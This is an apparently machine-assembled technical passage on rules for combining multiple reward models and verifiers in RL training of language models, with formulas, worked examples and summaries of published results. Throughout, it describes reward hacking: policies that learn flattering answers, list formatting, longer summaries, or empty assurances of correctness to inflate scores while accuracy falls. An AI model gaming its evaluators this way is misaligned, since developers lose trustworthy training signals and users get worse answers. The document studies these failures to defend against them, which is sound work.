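### Floors and caps on per-sample weights

Developers who want to keep weights that depend on the response can limit how much those weights vary. A *floor* sets a minimum weight for every evaluator, and a *cap* sets a maximum. With two evaluators, a floor of 0.3 is the same as a cap of 0.7.

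A capped version of the maximum gives the highest score a weight of $c$ and splits the rest equally among the others. With $K$ evaluators, this is the maximum at $c = 1$ and the mean at $c = 1/K$. If one evaluator overrates a response by $d$, the reward rises by at most $cd$. In the earlier example, the flattering response scored 0.9 and 0.2 and the honest one scored 0.7 from both evaluators, so the honest response gets the higher reward if $c$ is below 5/7 (about 0.71).

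For the exponential rule, the easiest way to add a floor $\epsilon$ is to mix in equal weights:

$$w_k' = \epsilon + (1 - K\epsilon)\,w_k$$

A small floor solves only part of the problem. With two evaluators, a floor of about 8.4% is enough to ensure that a higher score from either one never lowers the combined reward. But at $\tau = 0.25$, the flattering response still beats the honest one until the floor reaches about 26%. At that floor, the weights can vary only between 0.26 and 0.74, so the rule is close to the mean.

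Caps are also easy to get wrong in code. If the weights are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and the cap is 0.5, clipping the first weight leaves a total of 0.6. Dividing each weight by 0.6 brings the total back to 1 but raises the first weight to 0.83, well above the cap. The code should distribute the excess weight among the other evaluators instead.

### Benefit-of-the-doubt indices

Operations researchers have used favourable weights on purpose for decades. *Data envelopment analysis*, which dates from 1978, compares the efficiency of organisations by scoring each one under the weights that flatter it most. A *benefit-of-the-doubt* index does the same for countries or universities that have values on several indicators. If unit $i$ has the value $y_{ik}$ on indicator $k$, its score is the solution of

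$$\max_{w \ge 0}\ \sum_k w_k\, y_{ik} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k w_k\, y_{jk} \le 1 \ \text{ for every unit } j$$

The constraint is that no unit may score above 1 under unit $i$'s chosen weights. A unit therefore gets the top score of 1 if, under some set of weights, no other unit beats it.

Letting each sample choose its own weights is attractive because nobody has to decide what the weights should be. Cherchye, Lovell and colleagues (2005) used this method in *One Market, One Number?* to assess the European Union's internal market, where experts disagreed about how to combine the indicators.

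A unit can put zero weight on whatever it does badly, which is a known defect of this method. In *Benefit of the doubt approach to assessing the research performance*, which covers 37 public universities in Australia, Szuwarzyński warns that such full flexibility can produce unrealistic results. For example, with a weight of 1.11 on the first evaluator and zero on the second, the flattering response scores 1 and the honest one 0.78. The honest response also scores 1 under equal weights of 0.71, so the index ranks the two as equals.

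Szuwarzyński, like Cherchye and colleagues, restricted the weights. One common restriction limits the share of a unit's total score that each indicator can contribute. *Data-driven weights and restrictions in the construction of composite indicators* applies it to Croatia's regional development index. Weight restrictions are an established method, and Camanho, Zanella and Moutinho (2023) review them in a chapter, *Benefit-of-the-Doubt Composite Indicators and Use of Weight Restrictions*. If each evaluator in the example must contribute at least 30% of the total, the flattering response's score falls from 1 to 0.63, while the honest response still scores 1.

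Restrictions on shares become severe when a score is close to zero. If the second evaluator gave the flattering response 0.05 instead of 0.2, the response's index would fall to 0.21, because a tiny score can make up 30% of the total only if the total is small. The restricted index therefore behaves much like the minimum of the scores.

Weights need tighter restrictions in training than in a country ranking. A benefit-of-the-doubt index treats the indicators as accurate and only their importance as uncertain, but an evaluator's score may be wrong. A country also has only one set of statistics per year, whereas a policy writes thousands of responses and learns from the ones whose scores the weights happened to inflate.

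### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO normally adds the rewards together and then standardises the total within each group. *GDPO* (2026) reverses the order. It standardises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises the totals over the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. For response $i$, the total before the batch step is

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

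where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that GDPO is meant to fix a problem with ordinary GRPO, which can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. Suppose a group has two responses and two pass/fail rewards, and one response fails both checks. GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 1 and the other −1, whether the better response passes one check or both. GDPO gives them 1 and −1 if the better response passes one check, but 2 and −2 if it passes both, so passing both counts for more. On a tool-calling task, GDPO improved both the formatting reward and the correctness reward more than GRPO did.

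Normalising each reward separately can also keep a reward with a small weight from having a large effect. In an earlier example, correctness had weight 0.9 and brevity 0.1, no response in the group was correct, and GRPO gave the one short response an advantage of 1.73. If the developer applies the weights after normalising each reward, that response gets an advantage of only 0.17. The batch step rescales every group by the same factor, so the short response still counts for much less than a correct response elsewhere in the batch.

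However, GRPO's tendency to magnify trivial differences now applies to each reward separately. If an evaluator scores seven responses 0.70 and the eighth 0.71, the eighth gets a normalised score of 2.65 from that reward. The method also does not stop a policy from preferring an easy reward. In the comparison of reweighting methods described earlier, a model trained with fixed weights on separately normalised rewards still lost accuracy in exchange for shorter answers. If the weights depend on the response, normalising the scores first does not make the weighting rule any less favourable.

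### The mean, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement

The best-known comparison of rules for merging scores is by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They tested the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean score, the sum divided by $K$ is the variance of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

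Suppose four of five reward models give a bad response 0 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 5, while all five give a decent response 0.8. Ranking by the mean puts the bad response first, 1.0 to 0.8, while ranking by the minimum puts the decent one first, 0.8 to 0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the variance penalty lowers the bad response's score by 2 points, from 1 to −1.

To test the rules at scale, Coste and colleagues needed a known standard of quality, so they used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. It labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, each with a different random seed. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often human annotators disagree.

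When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, the gold score never declined with the minimum rule or the variance penalty. With the mean, it eventually declined if the labels were noisy. All three rules still outperformed a typical single reward model at the end, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

The minimum and the variance penalty also helped when Coste and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. They reduced the decline in gold score but did not remove it. Adding a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01, removed the decline without visibly lowering performance. With a single reward model, the drift penalty had to be 20 times as strong to remove the decline, and it noticeably lowered performance.

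Disagreement among the reward models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses that some of the reward models overrated. Four or five reward models were enough for most of the benefit.

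The variance penalty has two side effects that a developer should check. One evaluator's effect on the combined reward is

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_k} = \frac{1}{K}\big[1 - 2\lambda(r_k - \bar r)\big]$$

so once a score is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean, raising it further lowers the reward. That is useful if the high score is a mistake. It is harmful if the high scorer is the only evaluator that runs the code and the program works. The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100. Subtracting the standard deviation avoids the scale problem, and with two evaluators, the mean minus one standard deviation is exactly the minimum.

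(RaRE's filter, discussed earlier, handles disagreement by dropping the response from the update instead of marking it down.)

### What is wrong with the minimum

Taking the minimum score makes exploits hard to find, because a bad response has to satisfy every evaluator at once. However, it also lets any one evaluator veto good work. If a judge breaks and returns 0 for everything, all responses tie and the policy gets no reward signal. If a judge times out on a random 10% of responses and the code records a 0 for each, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one failure. In a group of eight equally good responses with one failure, the response that received the 0 gets an advantage of −2.65.

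An evaluator that works but is too strict flattens the signal in the same way. Suppose it accepts only 2% of good responses to hard prompts. Even if all eight responses in a group are good, there is an 85% chance that it accepts none of them, and the policy then learns nothing from that group. A strict evaluator with continuous scores does subtler damage because it sets the reward for most responses, as a lenient evaluator does when the reward is the maximum score.

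The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest zero point. The median has the same problem. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty during reward-model training that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

Even with that correction, Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior overall, though the differences between the rules were small. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum came out slightly ahead only for the smaller reward models on a summarisation task. Coste and colleagues got results more favourable to the minimum, and a likely reason is that their errors came from a different source. They flipped labels at random, which tends to mislead different reward models in different places, and the minimum helps most when that happens. Eisenstein and colleagues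 used real human preferences, which can give every model the same bias.

The median is a reasonable compromise when there are at least three evaluators. If one evaluator out of five is broken, it can't reject or approve a response by itself, because however extreme its score, the median stays between the middle two of the other four scores. But a lone evaluator that correctly detects a serious fault has just as little influence.

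### A sum that behaves like "all must be satisfied"

In a plain sum, a very high score on one quality can make up for a bad score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reduces this by transforming each score before adding:

$$R = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $r_k^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference score for evaluator $k$, such as its score for a typical response. For a reward model trained on comparisons, $\sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$ is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response to one with the reference score. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if the judgments are independent, $R$ is the log of the probability that the response is good according to every evaluator.

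Suppose one response scores 5 above the reference for helpfulness and 2 below it for harmlessness, and another scores 1 above on both. The plain sum ranks the first higher, 3 to 2. After the transform, the first has a 12% probability of being good on both counts and the second has 53%, so the second ranks higher.

This transform works because an evaluator's effective weight falls as its score rises, the reverse of favourable weighting. Raising a score increases $R$ at the rate $1 - \sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$, which is 0.95 when the score is 3 below the reference and 0.05 when it is 3 above. Unlike the minimum, the transform lets every evaluator keep some influence. In experiments that trained language models to be both helpful and harmless, it gave substantial improvements over the untransformed rewards.

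The transform's effect depends on the scale of the scores. For the public reward model whose typical gap was 0.02 to 0.10, the function is almost a straight line over that range, so the result is close to a plain sum. For a judge that gives ratings from 1 to 5, the output is no longer an estimated probability. The transform also has no lower limit, so a strict or broken evaluator that gives very low scores can still dominate.

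### Letting a verifier bound a reward model

A verifier that rarely accepts a wrong answer can limit the harm from a reward model that is easier to fool. HERO, the method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, introduced, does this in two steps. It first splits the group into responses that the verifier accepted and responses that it rejected. Within each part, it then rescales the reward model's scores to a narrow range:

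$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, s & \text{if rejected} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\, s & \text{if accepted} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ runs from 0 for the lowest reward-model score in that part to 1 for the highest. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, the setting for problems with easily checked answers, rejected responses get between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can reorder responses within each part but can never lift a rejected response above an accepted one. In the hybrid verifiers described earlier, by contrast, the second evaluator can overturn a rejection.

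Measurements on 750 responses to hard-to-check mathematics problems show why the verifier's result should take priority over the reward model's. The best rule-based verifier accepted 68.4% of correct responses and no wrong ones. The reward model, at its most permissive threshold, accepted 91.7% of correct responses but also 46.4% of wrong ones.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with each kind of reward. The table gives accuracy on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on 250 problems whose answers are hard to check by rule.

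| Reward | Four benchmarks | Hard-to-check set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Verifier alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Fixed sum, verifier weight 0.1 | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Fixed sum, verifier weight 0.5 | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Fixed sum, verifier weight 0.9 | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The fixed sums did about as well as the verifier alone, so the gain came from how HERO combined the two signals. Most of the gain seems to come from ranking the rejected responses. A version that graded only those and gave every accepted response the same reward reached 61.4% on the four benchmarks. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference.

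HERO also multiplies the rewards for each prompt by a factor that increases with the spread of the reward model's scores. Tao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0%. But in standard GRPO, a factor shared by all of a prompt's responses cancels when the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, so the gain must depend on implementation details or be due to chance.

The same division also weakens the bound. If the verifier rejects all eight responses, their rewards lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but dividing by the standard deviation rescales them to a standard deviation of 1. With evenly spaced scores, the top response gets an advantage of about 1.5 whatever the value of $\alpha$. The reward model alone therefore determines the advantages on prompts that the policy never solves.

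This matters because the reward model is least safe on those prompts. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-verify problems with the reward model alone, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. Despite this weakness, HERO scored 56.8% on the four benchmarks after training on such problems, compared with 47.4% for the verifier alone. A cautious developer could still skip groups in which the verifier gives every response the same result, or leave out the division by the standard deviation.

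HERO also carries the verifier's mistakes into the reward. A correct response that the verifier rejects gets a reward of at most 0.05, and a wrong one that it accepts gets at least 0.95. The method suits verifiers with a very low false-acceptance rate, and developers should measure that rate before using it.

### Errors that the evaluators share

All these rules depend on the evaluators making different mistakes. To test how to get that difference, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each was trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preferences, giving 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning.

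Averaging reward models worked better when their pretraining differed. With the largest reward models on the summarisation task, picking the best response by the mean of five differently pretrained models beat the starting policy's response 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the five shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same responses, so averaging them removed less of the error. Few developers can afford to pretrain several models, but the same reasoning supports choosing evaluators from different model families.

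Even the more varied ensembles still had the shared errors mentioned earlier. Training on the ensemble's mean score raised the share of responses in list format from about 8% in the helpfulness data to roughly 50%. On the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries left out numbers. Different pretraining barely helped, because every reward model gave higher scores to short, vague text.

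Eisenstein and colleagues suggest an explanation that also applies to penalties for disagreement. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad in their training data. On responses far from that data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. As training moves the policy toward such responses, the scores agree, so the penalty is close to zero and the minimum is as wrong as the mean.

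Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved a result that separates the two kinds of error. They consider a policy trained as well as possible, with a penalty for drift, on the mean of $n$ reward models drawn independently from the same source. As $n$ grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on $\bar r$, the average over all reward models the source could produce, and the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The policy therefore approaches the true optimum only if $\bar r$ is unbiased, meaning that it equals true quality.

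The reason is visible in the error of the mean score $R_n$, where $r^*$ is true quality:

$$R_n - r^* = (R_n - \bar r) + (\bar r - r^*)$$

More evaluators shrink only the first part. This is why adding judges to the leaderboard described earlier helped only up to a point.

The theorem gives a rate, but its guarantee isn't useful for a small ensemble. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1, the proof's worst-case constant is nearly five billion. The theorem also covers only the mean, and the paper contains no experiments with ensembles.

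In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) show how a shared error affects a long training run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics without answer keys. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Much later, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the policy learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

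Adding three frozen evaluators from other model families and averaging the four log-probabilities made the reward smoother but did not prevent the late collapse. This is stronger evidence than a failure of the ordinary mean would be. An average of log-probabilities punishes a response heavily if even one evaluator is nearly sure it is wrong, much as the log-sigmoid sum does. The policy found phrasing that most of the evaluators endorsed. (The jury of five judges described earlier failed for the same reason when all of them doubted the same correct answers.)

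Giving the evaluator a small share of the correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer on 10% of prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The evaluator was the policy itself, so training on those prompts may also have changed how it judged the others. A frozen evaluator would not benefit from this and might need more answers.

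### When one judge does better than five

Adding evaluators can also make the signal worse. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write both responses and the rubrics for grading them. A small frozen judge applied the rubrics, and the model earned a reward when its rubrics led the judge to score a better response above a worse one. In one set of experiments, the researchers replaced the single judge with five small judges and tried five ways of combining them.

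| How the rubric writer earned its reward | Policy's average on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One judge | 69.3% |
| Five judges, bonus for agreement and no score gap | 67.7% |
| Five judges, average score | 67.3% |
| Five judges, average score gap | 66.4% |
| Five judges, score gap plus bonus for agreement | 66.2% |
| Five judges, majority vote | 66.2% |

Li, Xin and colleagues attribute the problem with averaging scores to differences in how the judges used the scale, which can distort the ranking. Averaging also produced the least accurate rubrics, which scored 37.9% on a benchmark of preference judgments, compared with 46.0% when using one judge.

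These results are a reason to check judges before adding them, but they don't show that one judge is generally better. The rules rewarded rubric writing, so they affected the policy's responses only indirectly. The policy's average also ranged from 66.5% to 69.0% when only the size of the single judge changed, which covers most of the gap between one judge and five. Four of the five judges had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and weak judges are the most likely to dilute a better one.

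Before training, a developer can test whether combining evaluators helps by comparing each evaluator with the combination on a few hundred labelled pairs. If the combination ranks the pairs no better than the best single evaluator, the extra evaluators are more useful as held-out checks for monitoring.

### Which errors call for which rule

| What testing shows about the evaluators | Rule to try first | What to watch for |
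|---|---|---|
| Similar accuracy, independent random errors | Mean of standardised scores | A weak evaluator diluting a strong one |
| Accurate on different kinds of prompt | Prompt-only weights, with a cap | Exploits of the evaluator with most weight |
| Lenient towards different bad responses | Log-sigmoid sum, disagreement penalty or minimum | Vetoes of good work |
| One evaluator sometimes breaks or gives extreme scores | Median of three or more | A lone correct objection being ignored |
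| One evaluator too strict | Mean or median, after repairing or recalibrating it | Hard prompts with no accepted responses |
| Rewards with different scales or spreads | Separate normalisation | Trivial differences becoming large; the easier reward winning |
| A precise verifier and a reward model that is easier to fool | Verifier bounds the reward model | Groups in which every response gets the same verdict |
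| The same mistake in every evaluator | No combining rule; add true answers or a different kind of check | Agreement that looks like confidence |
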